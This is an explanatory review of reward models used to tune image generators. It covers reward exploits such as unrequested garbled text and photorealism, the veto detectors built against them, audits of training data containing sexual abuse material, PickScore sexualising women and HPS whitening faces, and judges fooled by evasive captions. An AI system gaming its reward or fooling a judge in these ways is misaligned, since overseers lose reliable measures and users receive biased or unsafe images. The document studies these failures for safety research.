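Simply using more rewards doesn't work either. The mixture published with DiffusionNFT combines PickScore, HPSv2, a CLIP score, GenEval's object detector and text recognition. FLUX.2-dev trained on this mixture won only 29.0% of comparisons.

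With all three rewards, the win rate rose slowly as the preference model learned from more comparisons, from 0.537 with 10,000 to 0.607 with 100,000 and 0.642 with the full set.

The same pattern appeared on Ideogram-4, a smaller generator known for its lettering. The win rate was 0.266 for preference alone, 0.401 for preference and faithfulness, and 0.553 for all three. Every Ideogram-4 run, including "preference alone", also used a reward for accurate lettering, because training had damaged the model's ability to write text.

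### Two exploits and a veto

The researchers examined 205 failures of the best FLUX.2-dev model and found two recurring exploits. In one, the generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, such as meaningless letters on a napkin. In the other, it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt specified something else. For example, a prompt for an illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish children's author, produced something close to a photograph.

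Garbled text and excessive realism each have their own detector. A judge can spot garbled text in a single image. Excessive realism is harder to judge from one image, so the judge compares the image with one that the base model made for the same prompt. This second detector applies only when the prompt asks for a style other than photography.

The detectors work as a veto on the preference reward:

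$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}},\,0)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if either detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. If an image with a preference reward of 1.5 contains garbled text, its reward drops to 0, the batch average. A reward already below that, such as −0.8, stays the same. An image without an exploit keeps its reward but gets no bonus for avoiding exploits.

In the Gemini comparison, using the detectors as a veto had a win rate of 0.635, while adding their score to the total as a fourth reward had a win rate of only 0.526. The gap was wider with PickScore in place of the Arena reward, at 0.571 against 0.419. If the score is added, a generator could raise its reward just by satisfying the detectors, perhaps with flat, textless pictures that are no better otherwise.

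The veto didn't improve the generator overall, however, since the version without any detectors had reached 0.642. It did change which comparisons the generator won. Clean lettering accounted for 9 per cent of its wins instead of 3, and fidelity for 16 per cent instead of 9, but it had 234 clear losses to the base model instead of 204. This suggests that the veto reduced the exploits but made the generator worse in other ways.

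Because the two versions failed on mostly different prompts, the researchers made a third model by averaging the two versions' weight changes. It scored 0.660 with Gemini and 0.572 with GPT-5.4. Averaging two checkpoints from the same run scored only 0.644 with Gemini, so most of the gain probably came from combining the two reward recipes.

A veto can only stop exploits that someone has already found. The researchers had to train a generator, look through its failures and write the detectors before training again. A different generator might have different exploits. They saw no clear exploits in Ideogram-4, so they gave it no detectors.

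### Results with real users

The researchers then entered the models on Arena. The averaged version of FLUX.2-dev reached an Elo rating of 1202, up 69 points from the original's 1133, which means users would prefer the tuned model's image about 60 per cent of the time. The version without detectors reached 1190. For comparison, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a 79-point gain from one release of its generator to the next. Ideogram-4 gained about 20 points and became the highest-rated open model on the early September 2026 leaderboard.

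These ratings come from real users rather than an automatic judge, so they are strong evidence that people like the images better, but weaker evidence that the images follow the prompt. Arena's votes also trained the preference reward, so any taste Arena users share, such as a liking for attractive faces, would raise both the reward and the rating.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only two base models, ran each experiment once, and did not have anyone check the checklist questions for errors. They add that their prompt filter removed very short prompts, prompts in other languages and prompts about obscure people or places, so the gains may be smaller for those.

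### Safety in the Arena recipe

None of the rewards in this recipe concerns safety. The constraint reward comes closest, since it could in principle penalise unrequested nudity, but its general question is about extra objects, scenery and decoration, and it applies to fewer than a third of the prompts. The two detectors check only for garbled text and photorealism. MMRB2's judging instructions don't include safety either, so a model could produce more unsafe images without lowering its win rate.

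The rules for selecting training prompts require a detailed description of a single image in fluent English, and don't mention nudity, violence or other unsafe content. But the prompts had probably already been through a safety filter. Ban, Xie and colleagues removed "not safe for work" prompts from their Arena collection, and their 10,000 training prompts are probably the same ones the later study used, because both sets produced exactly 182,230 checklist questions. Such a filter keeps harmful requests out of training, but it doesn't lower the score of an unsafe image that the generator makes for a harmless prompt.

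A checklist would also reward a generator for including each harmful detail that a prompt requested. Su and colleagues warn that generators that follow prompts more closely could make it easier to produce misinformation and non-consensual images, and to get past safety filters that rely on generators being imprecise.

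## Sexualised images and demographic shifts caused by preference rewards

A preference reward can make a generator's images less safe if it was trained on choices that favoured explicit pictures. Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore, contained pornography and worse material. Later experiments found that raising an image's PickScore tends to sexualise the people in it, especially women, while raising its HPS or ImageReward score tends to make them White.

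### The audit of Pick-a-Pic

*Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for checking what a large collection of generated images shows. An object detector labels the objects it detects in each image, and the tool counts how often labels occur together. The researchers drew ten random samples of 1,000 examples each from Pick-a-Pic's training data. From each example they kept the image the user preferred, or one of the two at random if the user declared a tie.

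The labels "girl" and "woman" appeared alongside labels for nudity and underwear. When the researchers traced these labels back to the images, they found pornography, sexualised images of women and girls, and child sexual abuse material. They also found some sexualised images of men and boys.

The prompts in the published examples did not ask for nudity or sexualised content. "Japanese redhead woman" produced a naked figure, and "An asian woman" a sexualised one. According to the paper's appendix, some other prompts did ask for such material. The main text gives no overall rate, so the audit doesn't establish how common such images were.

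Pick-a-Pic's creators didn't publish their list of filtered words, but a word filter checks only prompts, and the problem here was in the images. The models that generated Pick-a-Pic's images had learned to associate some harmless phrases with nudity, much as Stable Diffusion 1.4 had with "japanese body".

Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues stress that users chose these images, but the choices are hard to interpret. Someone who typed a harmless prompt and got two naked figures could pick one, declare a tie or change the prompt. Picking one doesn't show whether they wanted nudity.

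A reward model learns from the differences between chosen and rejected images, so nudity that both share largely cancels out. But if an explicit image beat a clothed one, the model learns that nudity raises the score. The audit looked only at chosen images, so it doesn't show how often each case occurred. Comparing them with the rejected images would have helped estimate this.

The researchers also warn that generators sometimes memorise training images, so one trained on this data might reproduce abuse material. That risk applies to methods such as Diffusion-DPO, which train the generator on the images themselves. PickScore only outputs a number, so it can't reproduce an image, but it can reward a generator for making similar ones.

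### What happened to the dataset

The researchers sent the identifiers of the examples they had flagged to Pick-a-Pic's creators, who promptly took the dataset offline. LAION-5B was re-released in a cleaned version after a similar discovery, but Pick-a-Pic seems to have no cleaned version.

Researchers have continued to use the dataset. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trains on the first version, which the audit sampled, and describes it as a public dataset. *Personalize at Test Time* (October 2026) uses the same version to fit a separate reward to each of its 631 most active users. *FestDPO* (2026) uses the second version, which has 851,293 pairs. This doesn't show that the abuse material is still in the copies, since a research group could have removed the flagged examples. But the audit covered at most 10,000 of more than half a million examples, so removing only the flagged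 ones would leave most of the data unchecked.

*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) acknowledges that the second version of Pick-a-Pic contains "not safe for work" (NSFW) prompts, but still trains on it so that its results can be compared fairly with earlier methods. Its user study took prompts from HPDv2 instead, to spare participants violent or adult content. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues also trained Diffusion-KTO on Pick-a-Pic but used HPDv2 prompts when people judged its images, because they had found some Pick-a-Pic prompts suggestive or inappropriate.

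PickScore also remains in wide use. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) ranks candidate training pairs by PickScore and keeps a pool of 5,000 from each dataset it uses. It describes HPDv2 as having cleaner labels than Pick-a-Pic, but not as free of bias. PickScore may therefore affect which human choices a generator learns from, even when those choices come from a dataset other than Pick-a-Pic.

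### The effects measured in 2024

The first measurements of unsafe output after preference tuning showed small increases. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues warned that Pick-a-Pic's preferences might be skewed towards inappropriate images. The table gives the NSFW rates reported for their model, for Diffusion-DPO and for the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Prompts | Base model | Diffusion-KTO | Diffusion-DPO |
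|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 4.4% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| A safer set | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The choice of prompts affected the rate much more than tuning did. Relative to the base model, tuning raised the rate by 23 to 32 per cent on the Pick-a-Pic prompts and by 30 per cent on the safer ones, as one would expect if it strengthened a tendency the generator already had. But these differences could also be chance. If each rate came from 1,000 images, for example, the largest gap would be 58 images against 44, which is too small to rule out chance.

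The choice of reward also seems to matter. Jena and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and on HPSv2, using Pick-a-Pic prompts for both. They reportedly saw more NSFW images with PickScore, even for harmless prompts. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) says this is likely because ChatGPT's rewriting of the HPDv2 prompts also lowered their NSFW scores, while a notable number of NSFW prompts stayed in Pick-a-Pic despite its moderation.

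These results are now mostly of historical interest, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 date from 2022 and Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO optimise the generator only mildly.

### Sexualised images of women

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, applied much stronger optimisation pressure. They used the noise optimisation method ReNO to adjust each image's starting noise 100 times for one reward at a time. They tested several rewards on three generators that make an image in a single step: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a one-step version of PixArt-α.

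The prompts asked for a "full body photo" of a man or a woman. Some also gave the person's race, an everyday situation such as riding a bike or eating a pizza, or both. With six races and 35 situations, there are 504 prompts, and every prompt for a woman has an otherwise identical one for a man. Because the prompts match, any difference between the images of women and men comes from the generator, the reward or the measurements.

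The researchers measured each image before and after optimisation in two ways. A classifier sorted it into four levels, from neutral to high, and they counted everything above neutral as NSFW. They also computed how much of the visible person was bare skin. They did not count the face as bare skin, because close-up portraits would otherwise score high.

PickScore raised the NSFW rate and the amount of bare skin more than any other reward. The NSFW rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, and the increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. The largest rise in the NSFW rate was 25 points, for PickScore with PixArt-α. In the published examples, people appear undressed or in sexual poses as the score increases, although the prompt asked for neither.

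Measuring bare skin as well as using an NSFW classifier helps because these classifiers have biases. A classifier might flag a bare midriff on a woman but not on a man, which would exaggerate the gap. The amount of bare skin doesn't depend on that judgement, and it shows a gap of about the same size. The researchers acknowledge that bare skin isn't always a problem, since a man running on a beach may reasonably take his shirt off. They are concerned that the changes differ so much between men and women.

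The audit makes Pick-a-Pic a plausible cause of this, but ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, which were not trained on it, also raised the NSFW rate on SD-Turbo more for women than for men. Part of the effect may come from the generators, which learned from the web to show women in revealing clothes more often than men. Optimisation may then reach such images more easily when the subject is a woman. Retraining PickScore on cleaned data and repeating the experiment would help separate the two explanations.

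### Changes of race and gender

A second experiment tested whether optimisation changes the demographic group of the person shown when the prompt doesn't specify one. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues used prompts for 15 occupations, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They needed starting images of people from different groups, which generators rarely produce from such neutral prompts. They therefore used reference pictures from FLUX.1-dev to guide a search for starting noise that would produce, for example, a Black female doctor from the same prompt.

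This search often failed. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White people, but 1,114 of the 1,800 starting images were classified as White and only 78 as Latino.

CLIP assigned race and gender by comparing each image with photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender. Each generated person got the labels of the group whose average photograph was most similar. After the image's score was raised, CLIP classified it again.

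The first four columns of figures in the table give the share of images that changed to White. The average weights the three groups equally. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, gives the White share of all 1,800 images afterwards, compared with 62 per cent at the start.

| Reward | Asian to White | Black to White | Latino to White | Average | White share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
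| HPS | 93% | 86% | 88% | 89% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 84% | 80% | 64% | 76% | 90% |
| CLIP | 40% | 33% | 36% | 36% | 67% |
| PickScore | 31% | 8% | 24% | 21% | 54% |
| Aesthetic score | 16% | 6% | 38% | 20% | 44% |
| Neutral baseline | 15% | 10% | 33% | 20% | 61% |

With HPS or ImageReward, nearly everyone in the images ended up White. PickScore, the worst reward for nudity, changed non-White people to White only about as often as the neutral baseline did, and it changed enough White people to other groups that the White share fell. A developer who replaced PickScore with HPS to avoid sexualised images would therefore risk making nearly everyone White.

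ImageReward also changed 39 per cent of women into men, but only 10 per cent of men into women. CLIP changed 26 per cent of women into men and 13 per cent of men into women. For the other two preference rewards, PickScore and HPS, the two rates were much closer to each other.

The neutral baseline is needed because changing the starting noise can change the person in the image whatever the reward is. The baseline is a formula that uses no training data, so it can't have learned anything about race. It divides a greyscale copy of the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as the JPEG format does, and measures how much fine detail the blocks contain. The paper's main text describes it as rewarding fine detail and its appendix as penalising it. In either case, about 20 per cent of non-White people became White under the baseline, so only the excess over that, roughly 70 percentage points for HPS,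 is evidence about the reward.

Even this comparison is imperfect. The rewards have different scales and the researchers gave each its own weight, so 100 steps of optimisation may change an image more with one reward than with another. If the baseline altered the images less overall, it would also change the race of fewer people in them.

Running the optimisation in reverse helps rule out the possibility that HPS merely disturbed the images more than the baseline did, which should have had similar effects in both directions. When the researchers lowered the HPS score, 24 per cent of Black people in the images became White, compared with 86 per cent when they raised it. Lowering the score also turned 16 per cent of White people Black, compared with almost none when they raised it.

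The labels need more caution because CLIP assigned them and HPS is a version of CLIP tuned on human preferences, so the two models may share some mistakes. But PickScore is also a tuned version of CLIP, and training on it didn't turn generated people White. The researchers also considered measuring skin tone, but found that it depended too heavily on the lighting in the image. They stress that a generated person has no actual race or gender, and that their labels describe only how a model classifies the picture.

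### Scoring matched pictures

The second half of the paper leaves generation aside and tests the scores directly. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues took three collections of pictures in which the same face or scene appears in several versions that differ mainly in race or gender. They scored every version against the same prompt and fitted the equation

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender})$$

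where $s$ is the score, measured in standard deviations. For the prompt "a photo of a nurse", for example, $\beta_2$ is the difference between a woman's score and a man's. If the scorer judged only image quality, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ should all be close to zero.

Scores often differed between men and women, especially for jobs. On one collection of faces, about 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named an occupation. The gaps generally followed US employment figures, with men scoring higher in jobs that mostly men do and women in jobs that mostly women do. The exceptions all favoured men, who also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs that mostly women do.

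The gaps were smaller in a collection that showed people in uniform or at work. A plain portrait shows nothing that connects the person with nursing, so the scorer may rely on what nurses usually look like. The score is then a reasonable guess about which caption fits the face, but it does harm as a reward because a generator can raise it by making nearly every nurse a woman.

Race had a different pattern. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest", so the preference for White faces can't come only from associating them with good qualities. This ranking fits the optimisation results, because a score that favours White faces on every prompt pushes the search towards them.

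VQAScore asks a vision-language model whether an image shows what the prompt describes, and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. It showed a more familiar bias, ranking images of White people above images of Black people for flattering prompts and below them for unflattering ones. Asking whether an image matches its prompt, rather than whether people would like it, therefore doesn't remove the bias. The checklist rewards used to improve prompt fidelity rely on the same kind of question.

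Some versions of the same picture also differed in earrings, facial hair or small background details, which could affect the scores. Many of the prompts were also unlike the ones these reward models learned from. But the patterns held across several collections, and differences such as earrings are unlikely to explain a link with employment statistics.

Small score differences can have noticeable effects even without training. Suppose a system makes eight pictures of a pilot, four of men and four of women, and shows the user the one with the highest score. If the pictures are equally good but those of men score half a standard deviation higher on average, the user will see a man about 70 per cent of the time.

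None of these tests shows where the bias came from. The raters, the generators of the images they compared, and the models underlying the scorers could all have contributed. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their users' preferences might include biases. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues cite an analysis that found gender and racial preferences in the data behind HPS and PickScore.

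### Why the later effects are so much larger

Preference tuning raised the NSFW rate by at most 1.4 points in the 2024 figures, while PickScore raised it by 19 points for women in the 2026 experiment. The results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

The prompts alone might explain most of the gap. Every prompt in the 2026 experiment asked for a full-length picture of a person, while Pick-a-Pic's users also asked for landscapes, animals and spaceships. PickScore raised the rate by about 13 points on average across men and women. If only one prompt in ten asked for a full-length picture of a person and nothing else changed, the overall rate would rise by 1.3 points, about as much as in 2024.

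The 2026 study also counted an image as NSFW if the classifier rated it at any level above neutral. A stricter threshold would probably have given smaller numbers, but not necessarily a smaller gap between women and men.

The methods also differed in strength. Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO learn from recorded choices and never use PickScore, while ReNO follows PickScore's gradient for each image, so it can exploit a preference for bare skin that would be only weakly present in those choices. The researchers also used each reward on its own, while developers often combine several, which may reduce the effect of a fault that only one of them has.

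The 2026 experiment didn't train any generator's weights, so its rates can't be assumed to hold for a reward-tuned model. One-step generators also have their own biases, partly because they learn to imitate slower models. Training on PickScore with GRPO or DRaFT would strongly optimise the same score, and could plausibly have effects closer to ReNO's than to Diffusion-DPO's. A developer could check by running the 504 prompts before and after tuning. Even a small increase would matter more with tuning, which changes every image the generator makes afterwards, than with noise optimisation, which changes only the images it is run on.

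## Whether a high reward is evidence that an image is safe

Since raising PickScore can undress the people in a picture, a high PickScore can't guarantee that an image is safe. It could still be evidence of safety if unsafe images usually scored lower than safe ones. The argument that preference rewards work this way has four premises:

1. When raters compare two images, they prefer the safer one.
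2. Their choices carry that preference into the data.
3. The reward model learns it from the data.
4. It survives when a developer optimises the score.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating odds, shows what would count as evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{high score})}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{high score})} = \frac{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{unsafe})}\times\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}$$

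Suppose 3 per cent of a generator's images are unsafe, so the odds that an image is safe are about 32 to 1. If unsafe images get high scores twice as often as safe ones, the odds among high-scoring images are about 16 to 1. About 94 per cent of high-scoring images are then safe, compared with 97 per cent of all images, so a high score is evidence against safety. A developer who noticed only that most high-scoring images were safe could easily conclude the opposite.

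### Raters and their choices

People can recognise most unsafe images and largely agree about them. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, eight annotators rated generated images for five kinds of harm. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was about 0.85 for both sexual content and violence, and about 0.6 for hate speech and stereotypes, which depend more on context. All eight shared a Greek cultural background, so a more mixed group might agree less. Most people presumably also dislike harmful content they didn't ask for. If two pictures of a park are equally attractive and one contains a corpse, people should usually prefer the one without it.

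But people may still choose an image they recognise as harmful. Someone who asks for a horror scene may well prefer the bloodier picture, and Pick-a-Pic's users sometimes chose pornographic images even for harmless prompts. The first premise is therefore plausible for harm that nobody requested, but much less plausible for harm that the prompt asks for.

ImageReward provides the best support for the second premise, because its developers told raters to put harmlessness ahead of the match to the prompt in most cases. Ban, Xie and colleagues say the raters also scored each image for harmlessness, but the reward model was trained only on their rankings. It could therefore learn a preference for safety only from pairs in which one image was more harmful than the other, and raters could skip the clearest cases of harm.

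### What reward models learn

A reward model that predicts people's choices well should have learned most of what influences them, but its overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well it judges rare kinds of pairs. According to Ma and colleagues, HPSv3 picks the preferred image in 85.4 per cent of HPDv2's test pairs and 76.9 per cent of HPDv3's. If safety decided one comparison in a hundred, a reward model could get all of those wrong and still be 99 per cent accurate.

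Testing this directly requires pairs of images that differ in safety. For *MJ-BENCH*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) built two sets of such pairs and had people check every pair. For the "toxicity" set, they took prompts about crime, shocking scenes and disgusting things from I2P, the collection of real users' prompts. A language model removed the one or two most harmful words from each prompt, for example turning "a disgusting forest path" into "a forest path". The generator SDXL then made one image from the original prompt and one from the cleaned version.

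The second set began with about 2,000 nude or otherwise sexual images from the web and existing datasets. The classifier NudeNet located the exposed body parts, and an image-editing model covered them, usually with clothes. This produced 472 usable pairs, which make up more than four fifths of the safety test.

The table shows how often each judge scored the safe image higher, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures with and without ties. For models that output a score, a tie means the two scores differed by less than a set margin.

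| Judge | Safe image higher | Tie | Unsafe image higher | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 13% | 62% | 25% | 33% |
| ImageReward | 25% | 36% | 39% | 39% |
| HPS v2.1 | 19% | 54% | 27% | 41% |
| PickScore | 37% | 12% | 51% | 42% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 27% | 50% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini Ultra | 13% | 86% | 1% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 65% | 0% | 100% |

CLIP and all three preference rewards picked the safe image less often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4o never scored the unsafe image higher, but it gave both images the same score in about two-thirds of pairs. Training on such scores wouldn't push a generator towards unsafe images, but in most cases it wouldn't discourage them.

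BLIP-v2, another small model that matches images with text, reached 66 per cent. However, it scored below chance at judging both prompt fidelity and artefacts, so its result seems to reflect a tendency to pick the wrong image more than a preference for safe ones.

### The prompts behind the MJ-Bench result

The preference rewards' poor results come almost entirely from the nudity pairs.

| Scorer | Toxicity pairs | Nudity pairs |
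|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 94% | 8% |
| ImageReward | 96% | 18% |
| HPS v2.1 | 88% | 15% |
| PickScore | 87% | 32% |

The prompts probably explain much of the difference. A vision-language model wrote the captions for the nudity pairs, and the paper's example of an original caption describes a nude woman in a provocative pose. A scorer that rewards fidelity to that prompt should prefer the nude version to the clothed one. For 177 "evasive" pairs, Chen and colleagues had the model write captions intended to make a judge prefer the unsafe image, for instance by describing it as a Renaissance painting.

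The paper doesn't specify which prompt accompanies the toxicity pairs. CLIP has no safety training but still scores 94 per cent on them. This suggests that the scorers received the cleaned prompt, which fits the safe image better. In that case, the high scores on toxicity and low scores on nudity could both come from rewarding fidelity to the prompt.

HPS v2.1 may also have preferred some nudes because they were unedited. The safe image in each nudity pair is an edited copy of the nude, and covering part of a body can leave visible flaws. When ties were excluded, HPS v2.1 picked the undamaged image in 93.5 per cent of MJ-Bench's artefact pairs.

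The comparison with GPT-4o isn't quite fair because Chen and colleagues told the vision-language models to check for violence, sexual content and other harms, while the preference rewards received only the image and prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy also depended on the rating scale. On the toxicity pairs, it was right 92 per cent of the time with a scale of 0 to 10, but only 46 per cent with five verbal grades from "extremely poor" to "outstanding". The detailed results also don't fully agree with the paper's main table, so small differences between judges mean little.

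MJ-Bench is strong evidence against relying on preference rewards to judge safety when a prompt describes something unsafe, because any preference for safety they have learned is too weak to outweigh fidelity to the prompt. It is only weak evidence that these rewards give higher scores to images containing nudity nobody requested.

### Generators tuned on each judge

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a judge's errors affect a generator trained on its choices. They used DPO to tune six copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on 1,200 of a different judge's safety comparisons between images. People then ranked the six generators' images for 100 prompts, with 1 as the best rank.

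| Judge | Average rank for safety | Share of first-place votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 1.64 | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.89 | 17.4% |
| GPT-4-vision | 1.94 | 16.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.10 | 16.2% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.5 | 2.35 | 15.3% |
| HPS v2.1 | 2.39 | 15.4% |

In the safety ranking, the generator tuned on HPS v2.1 came last by average rank, though the one tuned on InternVL, an open vision-language model, got slightly fewer votes. When people ranked a separate set of six generators for how well they followed prompts, the HPS version came first by both average rank and votes. Tuning on the judge that works best for prompt-following therefore doesn't necessarily produce the safest images. The safety ranking didn't include the untuned generator, so it doesn't show whether training on HPS made the images less safe or just improved their safety less than training on the other judges did.

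### High scores for gory images

The figures in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* suggest that releasing only images that score above a threshold would be a poor safety filter. The paper covers five generators and five kinds of harm. In 24 of the 25 combinations, images for the harmful prompts had a higher average HPS v2.1 score than images for the original news captions.

Images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had an average HPS score (multiplied by 100) of 26.3 for ordinary captions and 30.8 for gory prompts. People judged that 98 per cent of a sample of the images for gory prompts contained violence or gore. A minimum score of 28 would therefore exclude a harmless image with the average score for ordinary captions but allow a gory image with the average score for gory prompts.

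This doesn't show that gore itself raises the score, because preference rewards aren't trained to compare images from different prompts, and a vivid description of an injury may be easier to match than a caption naming a politician, a television network and a date. ImageReward's results were more mixed. With all five generators, its average score rose for gore but fell for sexual prompts. It may have learned to penalise sexual content, or the generators may have failed to draw what those prompts described, since people found sexual content in fewer than half of the images.

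### Better judges

The most direct way to address these results is to use a judge trained or instructed to assess safety. In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built LLaVA-Reward, a vision-language model with a separate small add-on for each criterion. The safety add-on learned from about 8,100 images individually labelled safe or unsafe, so it could learn that two images are both unsafe.

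On MJ-Bench, the larger version of LLaVA-Reward scored the safe image higher in 59 per cent of pairs, the unsafe image higher in about 4 per cent, and the two equally in the rest. Accuracy improved partly because the final score draws directly on the image's features, which otherwise fade as they pass through the network. Without this connection, the smaller version's accuracy, excluding ties, fell from 92 to 81 per cent.

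A model can be good at classifying unsafe images and still be a poor reward. ImageGuard, a vision-language model built to detect unsafe images, did fairly well at labelling individual images in other datasets, but it rated both images equally in every MJ-Bench safety pair. Zhou and colleagues attribute such ties to the small differences between the paired images and the models' coarse ratings. Training on tied ratings would not push the generator towards the safe version.

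General-purpose models have improved as well. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on removing unwanted content from generators, reports that Qwen3-VL-8B was right in 94.7 per cent of MJ-Bench's safety pairs when ties were excluded. Its accuracy was only 41.8 per cent when ties counted as errors, because it tied on more than half of the pairs. A small open model now performs about as well as GPT-4o did in 2024, but ties are still its most common failure.

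A reward also depends on what the judge is asked to assess. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained reward models that take the criterion as a written instruction, so a developer can ask for something other than general preference. Their model agreed with people's judgements under the stated criteria 73.7 per cent of the time, excluding ties, averaged over tasks that included text, video and audio as well as images. Telling a reward model to judge safety therefore doesn't guarantee that its score will measure safety.

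*Read It Back* (2026) presents a reward that uses an existing vision-language model without further training. In one version, a model that can both generate and interpret images scores its own output. The paper warns that these scores may not always reflect safety requirements, and recommends adding safety filters, bias audits and human evaluation before release.

### When the developer optimises the score

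If a reward model gave unsafe images lower scores, training a generator on those scores should make it safer. Suppose 3 per cent of the base model's images are unsafe and score 1 point lower than the rest. At the optimum for a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of an unsafe image are divided by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the unsafe share falls to 0.4 per cent.

However, the premise has to hold for nearly every kind of unsafe image, not just on average. For example, the reward model might overrate one kind, perhaps glamorous nudity, that makes up one in thirty of those unsafe images, and score it 2 points higher than a safe image.

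| Kind of image | Share before | Score | Multiplied by | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 97% | 0 | 1 | 94.3% |
| Unsafe, scored low | 2.9% | −1 | 0.14 | 0.4% |
| Unsafe, overrated | 0.1% | 2 | 54.6 | 5.3% |

The last column is rescaled to add up to 100 per cent. The unsafe share nearly doubles, from 3 to 5.7 per cent, even though the reward model scored 29 of every 30 unsafe images correctly. A test on the base model's images would have shown that unsafe images usually scored lower, but would not have predicted this increase. The noise-optimisation experiments with PickScore show that a real preference reward can have such a weakness.

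### Beauty can pay for harm

Suppose a developer sums a preference reward and an accurate safety score. An unsafe image can still get a high total if it is attractive enough. In this invented example, both scores are in standard deviations from the average.

| Image | Preference | Safety | Sum | Sum with safety doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and harmless | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Striking and gory | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
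| Spectacular and gory | 4.0 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

When a reward adds the scores for beauty and safety, a striking gory image can score higher than a harmless one. Doubling the weight on safety can reverse that order, but a gory image with a high enough beauty score will still score higher overall. Many reward models have no fixed maximum score, so no weight is certain to be high enough, and training pushes the model toward images whose beauty outweighs the penalty.

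A hard limit avoids this. A developer who rejects every image with a safety score below −1 will reject both gory images, however impressive they look.

Hard limits also matter when every image for a prompt is unsafe. If the reward is a sum of scores, GRPO would reinforce the best-looking of four equally gory images. If every rejected image gets the same low reward, the four tie and the generator learns nothing from them. But it also learns nothing when one of the rejected images is nearly acceptable. A developer could avoid this by ranking rejected images on safety alone, below all the accepted ones.

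The veto that Ban, Hsu and colleagues used against garbled text cancels an image's positive preference reward but leaves its reward for faithfulness to the prompt. If a developer used the same veto for safety, a gory image could still earn a high total reward by showing every wound the prompt described, so a safety veto would have to block the whole reward.

Keeping safety separate also makes it easier to check. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an aesthetic reward and detectors of unsafe content in training, then measured the results with Q16, a detector not used in training.

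### Harms that depend on facts outside the picture

Even an excellent reward model can't detect everything that makes an image harmful if its score depends only on the image and the prompt. A nude portrait may show someone who commissioned it or someone who never consented. A realistic picture of a flooded street may be a film storyboard or fake news. If the image and prompt are the same in the harmless and harmful cases, the model must give both the same score. More training data can't fix this, because the input doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish them.

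*FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, covers images that can cause harm without showing anything overtly harmful. Its categories include fabricated evidence, imitation of authorities and simulated interfaces. A fake bank login page, for example, contains no nudity or blood. Given two such pages, a preference reward would probably favour the more convincing one, because it has cleaner lettering and fewer visual defects.

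Giving the judge more information, such as a record of consent or the age of an app's users, can work when someone requests an image. But during training, most of these facts don't exist yet because nobody has used the image.

A developer can also choose a broader rule that doesn't depend on consent, such as forbidding sexual images of any real person. This blocks some legitimate uses, and the judge still has to classify whether the person shown is real. It could recognise many celebrities, but it usually couldn't distinguish a private person's likeness from an invented face.

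## Rewards built to make images safe, and what they miss

A safety reward lowers an image's score when a second model judges the image unsafe. The second model may be an NSFW classifier, which estimates how likely an image is to show nudity or violence, or a vision-language model that answers a question such as whether anyone in the picture is naked. Developers usually combine this penalty with terms that protect quality and prompt fidelity:

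$$R(x,c) = q(x) + m(x,c) - \lambda\,u(x)$$

Here $q$ scores the image's quality, $m$ scores its match to the prompt, $u$ scores how unsafe it looks, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

A generator trained on the penalty alone could get a perfect score by making blank images. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) saw something close to this in *SafeDiffusion-R1* when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 only to avoid matching about 1,500 descriptions of nudity. The average unsafe score from NudeNet, the nudity classifier, fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but the images became blurred and lost their structure. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from a set of real photographs, worsened from 91 to 167.

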